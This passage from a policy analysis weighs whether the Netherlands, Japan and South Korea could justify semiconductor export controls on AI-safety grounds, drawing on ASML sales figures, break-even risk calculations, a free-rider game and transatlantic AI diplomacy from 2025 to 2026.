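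The allies nevertheless drew conclusions about their dependence on foreign AI. Aerdts wrote that the episode made it more urgent to strengthen European AI, and that until then the Netherlands would work with the EU and other "middle powers" to secure access to the models it needs. Four days after the shutdown, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026) asked the government to take the lead in creating the conditions for European frontier models, because other countries' unilateral decisions should not determine who can use AI. Dassen called for frontier development in June and a breathing space in September. The two positions could be consistent if European developers were more careful than American ones, but that would be as much an argument for changing who builds frontier AI as for building less of it.

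South Korea's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, similarly warned in August that export controls on the best models could return at any time, and that Korea must therefore keep building its own (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

This episode weakens the case that allies will accept a restriction because its purpose is safety. Washington surely made the reaction worse by consulting nobody and by cutting off people who used the models for defence. *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* (Aerdts, 2026) reports that by late June Washington had let about 100 cybersecurity and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. It had lifted the restrictions by the end of August. Allies might respond better to a rule they had helped to write. But the Dutch and Korean governments have now been refused a technology because of someone else's judgement of the danger,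 and under a target-neutral chip control they would be doing the same to others.

### What voters think

Public opinion gives these governments little reason to go further, at least in Japan and South Korea. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Only 16 percent of South Koreans said yes, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with about half of Americans. The Dutch and Japanese shares were in between.

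The polling company Ipsos surveyed about 23,000 people online in 31 countries in 2023. Japan again had the lowest share of respondents who said that products and services using AI made them nervous, at 23 percent.

Neither question mentions catastrophe. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear that a later model will help a terrorist, or can dislike AI because it threatens their job. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have shifted since.

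### Where the money goes

Japan and South Korea spend far more on building AI than on making it safe. In November 2024 Japan announced at least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for chips and AI by fiscal year 2030. South Korea's 2026 budget roughly tripled its AI spending, to 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion). In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the Korean government and Korean companies with more than 260,000 AI chips. That is well above the 145,000 estimated earlier for a training run the size of Grok 4's, although several owners will share the chips.

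Japan and South Korea have small AI safety institutes. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. South Korea followed in November 2024, with plans for a staff of about 30. Both institutes test models, write guidance and exchange findings with their foreign counterparts, but neither can order a company to withhold a model.

The Dutch government has spent less on both. It doesn't have a safety institute. In August, Aerdts expected to get an advisory report in September on creating one, and in November the cabinet was still looking into it. In the AI Deltaplan, a plan to strengthen Dutch AI, researchers had proposed an institute on AI's impact and safety, but Aerdts told parliament that the national budget has no money set aside for the plan.

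Dutch support for the AI industry is also modest:

- The cabinet said in March 2026 that it had no room in the budget to join a European tender for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. It still wants private investors to pay for them.
- It supports a smaller "AI factory" in Groningen, partly with European money. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) calls this a strategic investment.
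- It plans a national investment institution with €3 billion to €5 billion in capital, of which AI will get only a part.
- It has told the European Commission, with reservations, that it is interested in joining a French and German project to develop frontier AI.

A government can invest in AI and still take the danger seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI warn of catastrophe while building frontier models, and a government might reasonably want its own models to study or influence. But the spending does make the loss-of-control version of the safety argument harder for these governments to accept, because a limit on every frontier developer would also limit the Korean models that Bae wants and the European ones that the Dutch parliament has debated.

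### What the laws require

The laws differ a good deal in how much they demand of the developers of the most powerful models:

| | Netherlands (through the EU) | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | AI Act, 2024 | AI promotion act, 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| **Which models face special safety duties?** | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission designates | None | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that meet some further conditions |
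| **What must the developer do?** | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents | Cooperate with government policy | Assess and reduce risks, and set up a system for handling safety incidents |
| **Largest fine for breaking these duties** | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

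The EU has by far the strongest law. Its code of practice calls for developers to examine four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, large cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To sell a large model in the Netherlands, a company must deal with the same dangers that the ministers named in Seoul.

It is less clear how much credit the Dutch government deserves for this. The government says in its July strategy that it pushed for robust rules during the negotiations. But the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so the Dutch contribution to preventing a catastrophe is mostly indirect. National authorities supervise other uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. The Netherlands missed the August 2025 deadline for designating these supervisors, and the cabinet published a draft law only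 in April 2026. The draft gives coordinating roles to the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate (Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels* (2026)). Aerdts herself described the result of the delay as a "vacuum", according to Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris*.

South Korea's law also recognises that very large models pose special risks, which is more than most countries have done. But its fines would be negligible for a company that can afford such a model. On the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies about 29,000 H100-class chips for 100 days, and the largest possible fine is less than the price of one of those chips.

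Japan's law is meant to encourage AI. It mentions crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as dangers. It lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice, but contains no penalties. The government seems to rely on its safety institute and on companies' cooperation. That may work while Japanese companies are not training the largest models, but it gives Japan little experience of telling a developer to stop.

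### Does any official text connect AI safety to chip exports?

No known official Dutch, Japanese or Korean text gives catastrophic AI risk as a reason for restricting chips or chipmaking equipment. The evidence is strongest for the Netherlands, whose rules on chipmaking machines don't mention AI. For Japan and South Korea, the evidence is mostly ministers' public remarks, so a ministry paper that gives this reason could exist.

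Aerdts had good opportunities in 2026 to connect AI safety with export controls. In the questions about Anthropic's models, members asked about safety, American export controls and ASML. They also asked how the Netherlands could develop more technology that other countries depend on, "following the example of ASML", so that nobody would cut it off from AI. She answered with plans to make the Dutch economy more competitive. The July strategy also treats the chip industry as a source of economic and diplomatic advantage, and calls for using the country's position in the AI supply chain strategically. It has a separate action line on reducing the risks of strategic AI capabilities, which is broad enough to include export controls.

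This is close to Belfield's idea of using chips as leverage, except that the Dutch government wants access to AI in return rather than safety inspections. It already sees ASML as a bargaining chip and could ask a buyer's government for both, but so far its main published aim is access.

The government's technical views also weaken the case for chip controls. Aerdts told parliament that openly available models are coming close to the best closed ones, and that much of a system's ability comes from the software around the model. If she is right, keeping a developer from the largest training runs removes less danger than the safety argument assumes. She was partly reassuring members that Dutch companies had alternatives to Mythos, so this may not be a settled view of the risk.

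Aerdts said the government would discuss its analysis of risky dependencies, and any preparations for being cut off from foreign AI, only in confidence. Officials could also be discussing the safety uses of ASML's position confidentially.

### Do safety rules at home lead to limits on sales abroad?

Belfield expected governments that regulate frontier AI at home to want to keep chips from countries that don't. The EU and South Korea now have such rules, but neither has yet used them as a reason for export controls. One explanation is that the EU's AI Act, as Aerdts pointed out, covers every system sold in the EU wherever it was built, so the EU can demand safety tests from an American or Chinese laboratory without restricting its access to chips. But this works only on companies that want European customers. A model could still reach Europe without being sold there if it escaped from a foreign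 laboratory, or if criminals downloaded it and ran it themselves.

In other industries, governments sometimes apply their domestic rules to exports and sometimes don't. European companies have legally exported tens of thousands of tonnes a year of pesticides that the EU bans on its own fields. But the EU restricts exports of equipment used for torture and executions, and in 2011 it began requiring export licences for certain anaesthetics because American states were using them in lethal injections. That rule came from Europe's own rejection of the death penalty rather than from rivalry, and it affected an ally.

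Many jobs and sales depend on the AI trade, as they do on pesticide exports, whereas few European companies lost much by not supplying executioners. But exported pesticides mostly harm people abroad, while a runaway AI model could also harm the exporting country. That gives even a selfish government a reason to care about what its customers build.

The Dutch government is willing to restrict foreign business on security grounds. From January 2027 it will screen foreign investments in Dutch AI companies, as it already does for semiconductors. Economic affairs minister Heleen Herbert justified the screening by citing espionage, sabotage and cyber operations against the Netherlands (The Next Web's *The Netherlands is screening foreign investment in AI companies from January*). The government has so far kept its AI safety policy separate from these threats from hostile states.

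AI safety institutes could eventually connect safety concerns to export controls, because their model tests could supply the evidence a minister needs to refuse a licence on safety grounds. In Japan, the same ministry, METI, decides on export licences and oversees the agency that houses the AI Safety Institute. In South Korea, the institute is on the science ministry's side of government, while the trade ministry's side handles licences. The Netherlands licenses the most important chipmaking machines but does not yet have a safety institute.

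## Could a safety argument outweigh what the controls cost?

Even a government that fears an AI catastrophe has to decide whether a chip control lowers the risk by enough to justify what its companies lose. In simplified form, it gains from keeping a control if

Δp × L + A + P > S + R

where, for each year:

- Δp is the cut in the probability of a catastrophe that this particular control achieves;
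- L is what the catastrophe would cost this country;
- A is the value of alliance benefits, such as American military protection, that the country would lose by dropping the control;
- P is the cost of the American penalties it avoids;
- S is the income the country loses because its firms sell less to China;
- R is the expected cost of Chinese retaliation.

The safety argument affects only Δp × L. Every term measures the difference between keeping the control and dropping it, which matters most for S. If the Dutch government withdrew its rules while Washington still wanted them, Washington could block many of the same sales by requiring its own licences for ASML's machines, as it did with two models in 2023. The Netherlands would then regain little income and might also pay penalties.

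The inequality therefore probably holds for most existing Dutch controls today, even without the AI safety argument. It would be harder to satisfy if Washington lost interest. A and P would shrink, S would grow because the sales would become possible again, and Δp × L would have to cover the costs almost alone.

### What ASML sells to China

China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's total net sales in 2025, which include servicing and upgrades, according to the company's *2025 Annual Report*. Its share of machine sales was 33 percent, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (2026). Some reports mistakenly apply the 33 percent to all of ASML's revenue, which overstates its sales to China by more than €1 billion.

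| Year | ASML's total sales | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 36.1% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | 29.1% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | €44–45 billion | about 20% | about €9 billion |

The 2026 total is ASML's October forecast (ASML, 2026). Sources also disagree about what the 20 percent covers. Bakolia (2026), in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, applies it to the whole business, while Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) applies it to machine sales. If it covers only machines, China would buy roughly €6.5 billion of them, plus servicing, so €9 billion is reasonable but may be a little high.

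ASML's sales to China have fallen much less than China's share of its total sales, mainly because the AI boom has made ASML's other customers buy more. A government that looked only at the share, which has nearly halved since 2024, might overestimate how much of its China business ASML has lost.

### Japanese toolmakers and Korean plants

Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, depends on China more than ASML does. China provided 27 percent of its sales in the first quarter of 2026, down from 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024, according to Nikkei figures in World Journal's *日本五大晶片設備商 對中銷售首見下滑*. The company expects sales of ¥3.7 trillion this fiscal year, according to RTTNews' *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026). If China's share stayed at 27 percent, it would provide about ¥1 trillion of that.

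Tokyo Electron and four other large Japanese toolmakers sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment to China in the year to March 2026, at least 10 percent less than the year before. The three that make tools for building circuits on the wafer sold nearly 20 percent less, but TrendForce notes that Advantest, which makes testing equipment, sold about 20 percent more. AI demand elsewhere is helping to make up for the lost sales. Tokyo Electron's finance chief expected tools for advanced chips to offset the decline in China, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025).

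South Korea is exposed mainly through the Samsung and SK hynix memory plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian, which the companies can't move if relations with either government worsen. The draft MATCH Act exempts equipment exports to existing foreign-owned plants in China, but The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* notes that it doesn't clearly cover repairs, calibration or software updates. Without those services, the plants could lose output even if they keep their machines.

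South Korea's diplomacy reflects its exposure to both the United States and China. Seoul sent a vice foreign minister to a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip supply chains, and declined to send senior officials to an AI conference in Shanghai, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*. But Seoul still helped eight Korean companies show their products to Chinese buyers.

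### How China could retaliate

China produces most of the world's supply of several minerals that chipmakers and their suppliers need, and it has restricted exports of them during past disputes. In 2010, rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for some weeks during a dispute over islands, although Beijing denied imposing an embargo. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its first chip export rule, Beijing announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, it banned their sale to the United States the day after Washington announced a large package of chip export controls.

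The rare earth rules of 2025 were more relevant to ASML, which uses magnets containing these metals. ASML began preparing in early 2024 and had seen no material effect on customers by the time of its report. Beijing suspended the restrictions for a year in November 2025 under a trade agreement with Washington, so it could also use them to bargain.

Retaliation may hit companies that have nothing to do with chip exports. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China. The plant packages simple chips for cars, and European carmakers soon warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. The dispute was over control of a company rather than an export rule, but it showed how quickly China could harm the Netherlands' trading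 partners.

Beijing has also threatened retaliation over the MATCH Act, according to Bakolia. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds that obeying an American servicing ban could expose ASML to lawsuits under China's blocking rules, which are meant to stop companies from complying with foreign sanctions. Nobody can reliably estimate the losses from these threats. If the United States and China settled their dispute over chips and only the Dutch kept their controls, R might rise, because Beijing would have only one government left to pressure.

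### A break-even example

Suppose that a control cost the Netherlands all of ASML's sales to China, about €9 billion a year. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 20 years of Dutch GDP. At about €1.2 trillion a year, that is €24 trillion. Leaving aside the alliance and retaliation, the control breaks even when

Δp = €9 billion ÷ €24 trillion ≈ 0.0004

or about 0.04 percentage points a year. If the control removed one catastrophe in every 2,700 years, it would pay for itself.

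The same calculation for Japan gives an even lower threshold. The five toolmakers' China sales come to about 0.011 percent of 20 years of Japanese GDP, less than a third of the Dutch figure, because Japan's economy is much larger.

Twenty years of GDP is an arbitrary figure. It leaves out the value of lives, and human extinction would be worse than any number of lost years, while a severe cyberattack might cost only a small part of one. The threshold is also sensitive to the yearly cost of the control:

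| Yearly cost to the Netherlands | Break-even cut if a catastrophe costs 1 year of GDP | Break-even cut if it costs 20 years of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| €3 billion | 0.25 percentage points | 0.013 percentage points |
| €9 billion | 0.75 percentage points | 0.038 percentage points |
| €18 billion | 1.5 percentage points | 0.075 percentage points |

The top row is probably closest to the cost of losing ASML's China business, before any retaliation. ASML would lose less in profit than in sales. For every €100 of sales in 2025, it spent about €47 on making and servicing its machines and kept about €35 as operating profit. Much of the €47 pays suppliers, including Zeiss in Germany, and ASML wouldn't need their parts for machines it didn't build. At the same margin, €9 billion of sales brings in about €3.1 billion of operating profit, some of which goes to foreign shareholders and tax authorities.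 The short-run loss could be nearer €5 billion, because ASML would still have to pay for research and offices.

ASML's own estimate is consistent with this. According to IO+, ASML's finance chief warned that a full ban on servicing in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. Based on 2025 figures, the lost operating income would be nearly €2 billion. The estimate almost certainly includes lost machine sales, since ASML seems to earn only about €1.4 billion a year from servicing in China.

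Other customers could also buy some of the machines that China didn't get. ASML (2026) can make roughly 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026 and plans to make 30 percent more in 2027, but it expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026) shows Taiwan and South Korea each buying more equipment than China. These customers wouldn't replace all the lost sales, though, because many Chinese customers want older models and the AI boom may not last.

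The €9 billion also comes from sales that today's rules still allow, so it is the most that a total ban could cost. The current controls cost whatever China would spend on EUV and newer DUV machines if it could buy them, and that amount is unknown.

Some costs don't appear in a single year's accounts. Sales to China help pay for ASML's research, which cost €4.7 billion in 2025, and a smaller research budget could eventually weaken its lead. But if a catastrophe were as bad as the example assumes, a small cut in risk would outweigh even twice the cost.

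### How much risk would a Dutch control remove?

The uncertain part of the calculation is Δp, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much of that risk the control removes. Ministers have no good data on either.

Suppose they believed there was a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over the next 20 years, or about 0.5 percent a year. Many AI researchers in the survey that Scher and colleagues cite would find that plausible. A control costing €9 billion would then have to remove 7.5 percent of the world's total risk to break even, and one costing €3 billion, 2.5 percent.

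Those figures are high for controls that affect only China, which has about 3 percent of the two countries' combined computing power by ChinaTalk's estimates. Export controls slow large training runs in China but don't stop them. If risk were proportional to computing power, even stopping every one of these runs would just about justify the €3 billion and fall well short of justifying the €9 billion.

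Risk may not be proportional to computing power. Slowing Chinese developers would be worth more if they were less careful than American ones. But if the controls make the race more hostile, Δp could be negative, and a larger L would then make the controls look worse.

These judgements about China are easy to miss in a simple comparison of €9 billion with €24 trillion, and the rivalry rationale may influence how a minister makes them.

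### Do controls create Chinese competitors?

A control removes less risk each year if it drives China to make the restricted goods itself. Chinese toolmakers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to estimates by the broker Bernstein reported in the Hindustan Times. The research firm MIR, cited by World Journal, puts their share of wafer-processing equipment at 21 percent, up from 10 percent in 2021. Foreign firms' sales have fallen while total equipment spending in China has held at about $49 billion a year.

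These figures don't show how much of the rise the controls caused. China was already subsidising its own toolmakers before October 2022, and would have continued without the controls. MIR's figure for a wider category, which includes more lightly controlled packaging equipment, rose almost as fast, from 19 to 36 percent. That suggests industrial policy and ordinary competition explain a good part of the growth. Still, a Chinese fab that fears losing its foreign suppliers has a reason to try a local tool even when the foreign one is better.

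Lithography has been much harder to replace. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that people had been discussing a Chinese competitor for 25 years and that major competition was still unlikely. He said losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese firms "a lot more motivation", but they would have "a very, very long way to go" (quoted by Asianet Newsable). Fouquet has an interest in reassuring investors about competition and in warning governments against bans, as he did in September. But his two statements are consistent, because Chinese development can speed up under a ban and still be slow.

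Substitution also reduces the cost of controls, because an export rule doesn't cost ASML and Tokyo Electron any sales they would soon have lost to a Chinese rival anyway. But it especially weakens a policy of inspected sales, because the Dutch government would have no say over how a Chinese fab used a Chinese machine.

### Why let others benefit for free?

The Dutch already pay to prevent unlikely disasters. Their flood policy aims to ensure that by 2050 nobody behind the main dikes faces more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. But the dikes mainly protect Dutch people, whereas a chip control that prevented an AI catastrophe would protect everyone, including countries that had kept selling to China.

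The Netherlands produces about 1 percent of the world's GDP. If a catastrophe hurt every country in proportion to its economy, about 99 percent of the benefit of a Dutch control would go to other countries, while the Netherlands would bear nearly all the cost. For the world, a €9 billion control would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.0004 percentage points, a hundredth of the cut needed for the Netherlands to break even. A control could therefore be well worth its cost to the world and still cost the Netherlands more than it gains.

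American protection differs because Washington can withhold it from a country that leaves. A simple game with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the Netherlands and Japan can each restrict a tool at a cost of €5 billion, and each restriction gives both countries safety worth €3 billion. If both restrict, each gets €6 billion worth of safety for €5 billion. The table gives the Dutch result in that case and three others, in billions of euros.

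| What the restrictions do | Japan restricts: Dutch restrict / sell | Japan sells: Dutch restrict / sell |
|---|---|---|
| Each one lowers the risk by itself | 1 / 3 | −2 / 0 |
| The same, with €3 billion of US protection for a country that restricts | 4 / 3 | 1 / 0 |
| They lower the risk only if both countries restrict | 1 / 0 | −5 / 0 |
| The same, but a country that sells alone earns €2 billion extra | 1 / 2 | −5 / 0 |

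In the first row, the Dutch do better by selling, whether or not Japan restricts. Japan faces the same choice, so both sell, although both would be better off if both restricted. In the second row, American protection makes restricting always the better choice. The first-row result is a serious weakness of the safety rationale as a replacement for alliance pressure, because even governments that sincerely believe in the risk would be tempted to leave the cost to others.

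Washington is also limited in what it can credibly threaten. It is unlikely to abandon a NATO ally over one export licence, and American forces in Europe deter attacks on countries regardless of their chip policy. It can more easily withhold parts and licences. A safety coalition could in principle apply similar pressure by reserving AI chips or access to frontier models for its members. The Dutch government has good reason to value that access after the American shutdown of Anthropic's models in June.

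### When one supplier is enough to break the control

If the Dutch government let ASML sell EUV machines to China, the control on them would end, because there is no other supplier to withhold them. The free-rider argument therefore doesn't apply to the Netherlands, since it assumes that other countries will keep a control going after one stops. The Dutch choice depends only on the break-even test. That removes one excuse for leaving, but the country still gets only about 1 percent of the benefit.

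Most other tools have several suppliers, and China needs only one of them to sell, as in the third row of the table. The Dutch gain by restricting if Japan does too, but lose by restricting alone. Each government therefore mainly needs confidence that the other will restrict.

The fourth row adds what Washington calls backfilling. Once Japan has withdrawn, Dutch firms can take its customers as well as keep their own, which makes selling attractive again, so the temptation is greatest when everyone else is complying. Several Japanese and American companies sell competing etching and deposition tools, so a shared belief in AI risk would protect the controls on those tools less well than it would protect the EUV ban.

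### Restraint in return for restraint

Governments can also make their promises conditional, so that each keeps its controls only while the others keep theirs. A country then risks losing the others' cooperation if it cheats, and if it complies, it benefits from everyone's controls instead of only its own.

Conditional promises could change the Dutch calculation considerably. Suppose again that the yearly risk is 0.5 percent, and that an agreement combining export controls with limits on American developers would cut it by a fifth, or 0.1 percentage points. That is more than twice the cut the Netherlands needs to justify the full €9 billion. If the agreement would fail without the Netherlands, a Dutch minister could reasonably count the whole cut as the benefit of Dutch participation. ASML's position makes that condition more plausible for the Netherlands than for most countries of its size.

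But the Dutch could not credibly threaten to leave the controls and sell EUV machines to China if American laboratories exceeded their limits. Selling the machines would add to the danger the Dutch wanted to reduce, and would invite American penalties. The other governments would also need to see one another's licensing decisions, which members of today's supplier regimes often don't share.

The Dutch government has a more believable bargaining position on controls it has not yet accepted. Washington wants it to restrict more DUV machines and their servicing, and refusing costs the Netherlands no sales, although it may bring American penalties. The Dutch could offer some of those restrictions in exchange for binding safety limits on American developers. Dutch compliance would be easy to check from ASML's shipments, but Washington would have to be willing to discuss limits on its own companies.

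## Has the transatlantic split over AI safety since the 2025 Paris summit affected chip coordination?

Allied chip controls have mostly not suffered since the US and Europe split over AI safety at the Paris summit in February 2025. There, the US refused to sign a joint statement on AI, and Vice President JD Vance dismissed safety worries in front of European leaders. The US government seemed to rule out any bargain that would limit its own AI companies for the sake of safety. Yet the allies have kept adding controls, and no known chip decision changed because of the dispute. This suggests that disagreeing about AI safety doesn't make it much harder for governments to agree on chips.

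### Paris, February 2025

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations signed its closing statement, including China, the EU, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, but wrote almost nothing about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

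The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on harder national security questions. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The US government gave no detailed public reason, but Vance's speech made its objections fairly clear. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and criticised European rules that burden American technology companies.

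In the speech where he rejected the safety agenda, Vance also promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft and misuse, to work with allies to extend that protection, and to keep adversaries from gaining dangerous AI capabilities. He was therefore asking for more cooperation on export controls, because of rivalry with those adversaries.

Europe's position partly overlapped with Washington's. In the week of the summit, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment and dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The two sides disagreed openly about regulation, but the statement that Washington rejected would hardly have committed anyone to preventing a catastrophe.

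### From "safety" to "security"

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. But the institute kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

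The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but Lutnick also asked it to look for weaknesses and backdoors in foreign AI systems and to resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. The international network of safety institutes later dropped "safety" from its name too.

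The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "systemic risk". It covers serious harm, intended or not, to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that could spread widely because of a very capable model. The duties for developers of the largest models began in August 2025, and under the act as adopted the Commission could begin fining them a year later.

The wording matters for chip controls because "security" usually implies an adversary. A government worried about security has an obvious reason to refuse a Chinese buyer but less reason to inspect an American one. "Systemic risk" is closer to the loss-of-control argument, which applies to any developer, but the EU has not applied the idea to exports of chipmaking machines.

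### How far has Washington moved back?

The United States and Britain joined more than 80 countries and organisations in endorsing the closing declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, but this was at most a limited reconciliation. The United States could sign largely because the declaration was voluntary, dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and committed it to very little. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

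The US government's behaviour changed more during the year. In June it restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, apparently for a safety reason. In September President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (SI) by executive order, which is why recent American documents use that term (The Tribune, *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and Trump vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

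The US government also began to discuss AI dangers with China. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would work on ways to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent had discussed an emergency notification mechanism with China's vice premier in September, but it was not yet working.

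European governments had meanwhile become more explicit about the risk of catastrophe. On 9 November President Macron held a video meeting that produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which is much stronger than the statement of February 2025. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and "loss of control". The developers who signed also promised to set up ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use.

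The Dutch government's list of nine signatory governments includes the Netherlands, Japan and Britain, but not the United States or South Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the US government did not. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, reported that Bessent took part in the meeting. The next day it counted only six signatory governments, without Japan or Britain, so those two may have joined slightly later.

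This text also has weaknesses. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks strong enforcement. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

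Washington has therefore partly reversed the position Vance set out in his Paris speech. Senior American officials now treat dangerous AI as a subject for diplomacy, but they have not accepted the binding duties that the EU imposes, and they did not sign even a voluntary text that names loss of control as a risk.

### The chip rule that Europe opposed before Paris

The sharpest transatlantic dispute over AI chips began four weeks before the Paris summit, under President Biden. On 13 January 2025 his administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which divided the world into three groups of buyers:

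- 18 close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could import AI chips almost freely;
- most other countries could buy limited amounts, roughly 50,000 top-end chips each through 2027, with ways for approved data-centre companies to exceed the limit;
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out.

Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top group. The others, including Poland and Portugal, would have faced the limit. That limit was about a third of the 145,000 chips estimated earlier for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

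The framework also brought the weights of AI models under US export control for the first time, as CSIS notes. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The Commerce Department also extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to weights. It justified the framework partly on the grounds that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. This justification made the framework the closest any of these governments had come to basing a chip control on the misuse argument, although it sorted countries mainly by how friendly and trustworthy Washington considered them.

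Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU commissioners for technology and trade, objected immediately. They said the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. They complained about unequal treatment and access to chips, but did not dispute that advanced AI could be dangerous.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rules would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

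This sequence makes it harder to argue that the safety split hurt chip coordination. The American administration that agreed with Europe about AI safety wrote the chip rule Europe disliked most, and its successor, which mocked AI safety, removed the rule. A government can share an ally's fear of AI catastrophe and still respond by limiting that ally's access to chips.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

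Since then, Washington has pursued chip cooperation mainly through Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that the State Department launched at a meeting in Washington in December 2025. *Pax Silica*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster KBS World, lists Japan, South Korea and Britain among the signatories of its founding declaration. The Netherlands attended but did not sign. The signatories wanted stable supplies for the AI industry, less dependence on suppliers that could coerce them, and protection from unfair practices such as dumping. VOA reports that the State Department said at the time that it did not mean to isolate any one country.

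The Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed during the same trip on which he lobbied against the MATCH Act. The EU, Germany and Greece had also joined by then, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

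On 15 November 2026, six days after the new Paris text, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text, which is based on the principle that "economic security is fundamental to national security".

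The declaration commits the partners to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports and data networks, and sensitive technology, which includes the goods, software, knowledge and means of production that AI supply chains need. ASML's machines would fit that description. The partners consider a technology sensitive if "hostile actors" could use it to gain a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if its "unauthorized transfer or misuse could pose significant risks" to the partners' economic and national security.

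The text does not mention China or catastrophic AI risk. Its reference to misuse could cover a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen, but the partners measure the harm by their own economic and national security and do not mention mass death. The text would not cover an accident at an authorised laboratory in a friendly country, because that involves neither a hostile actor nor an unauthorised transfer. The partners also say they share a vision of growth led by "super intelligence", although according to a footnote some signatories use the term to mean only artificial intelligence. MIRI's draft treaty uses the same word for the technology it is meant to stop.

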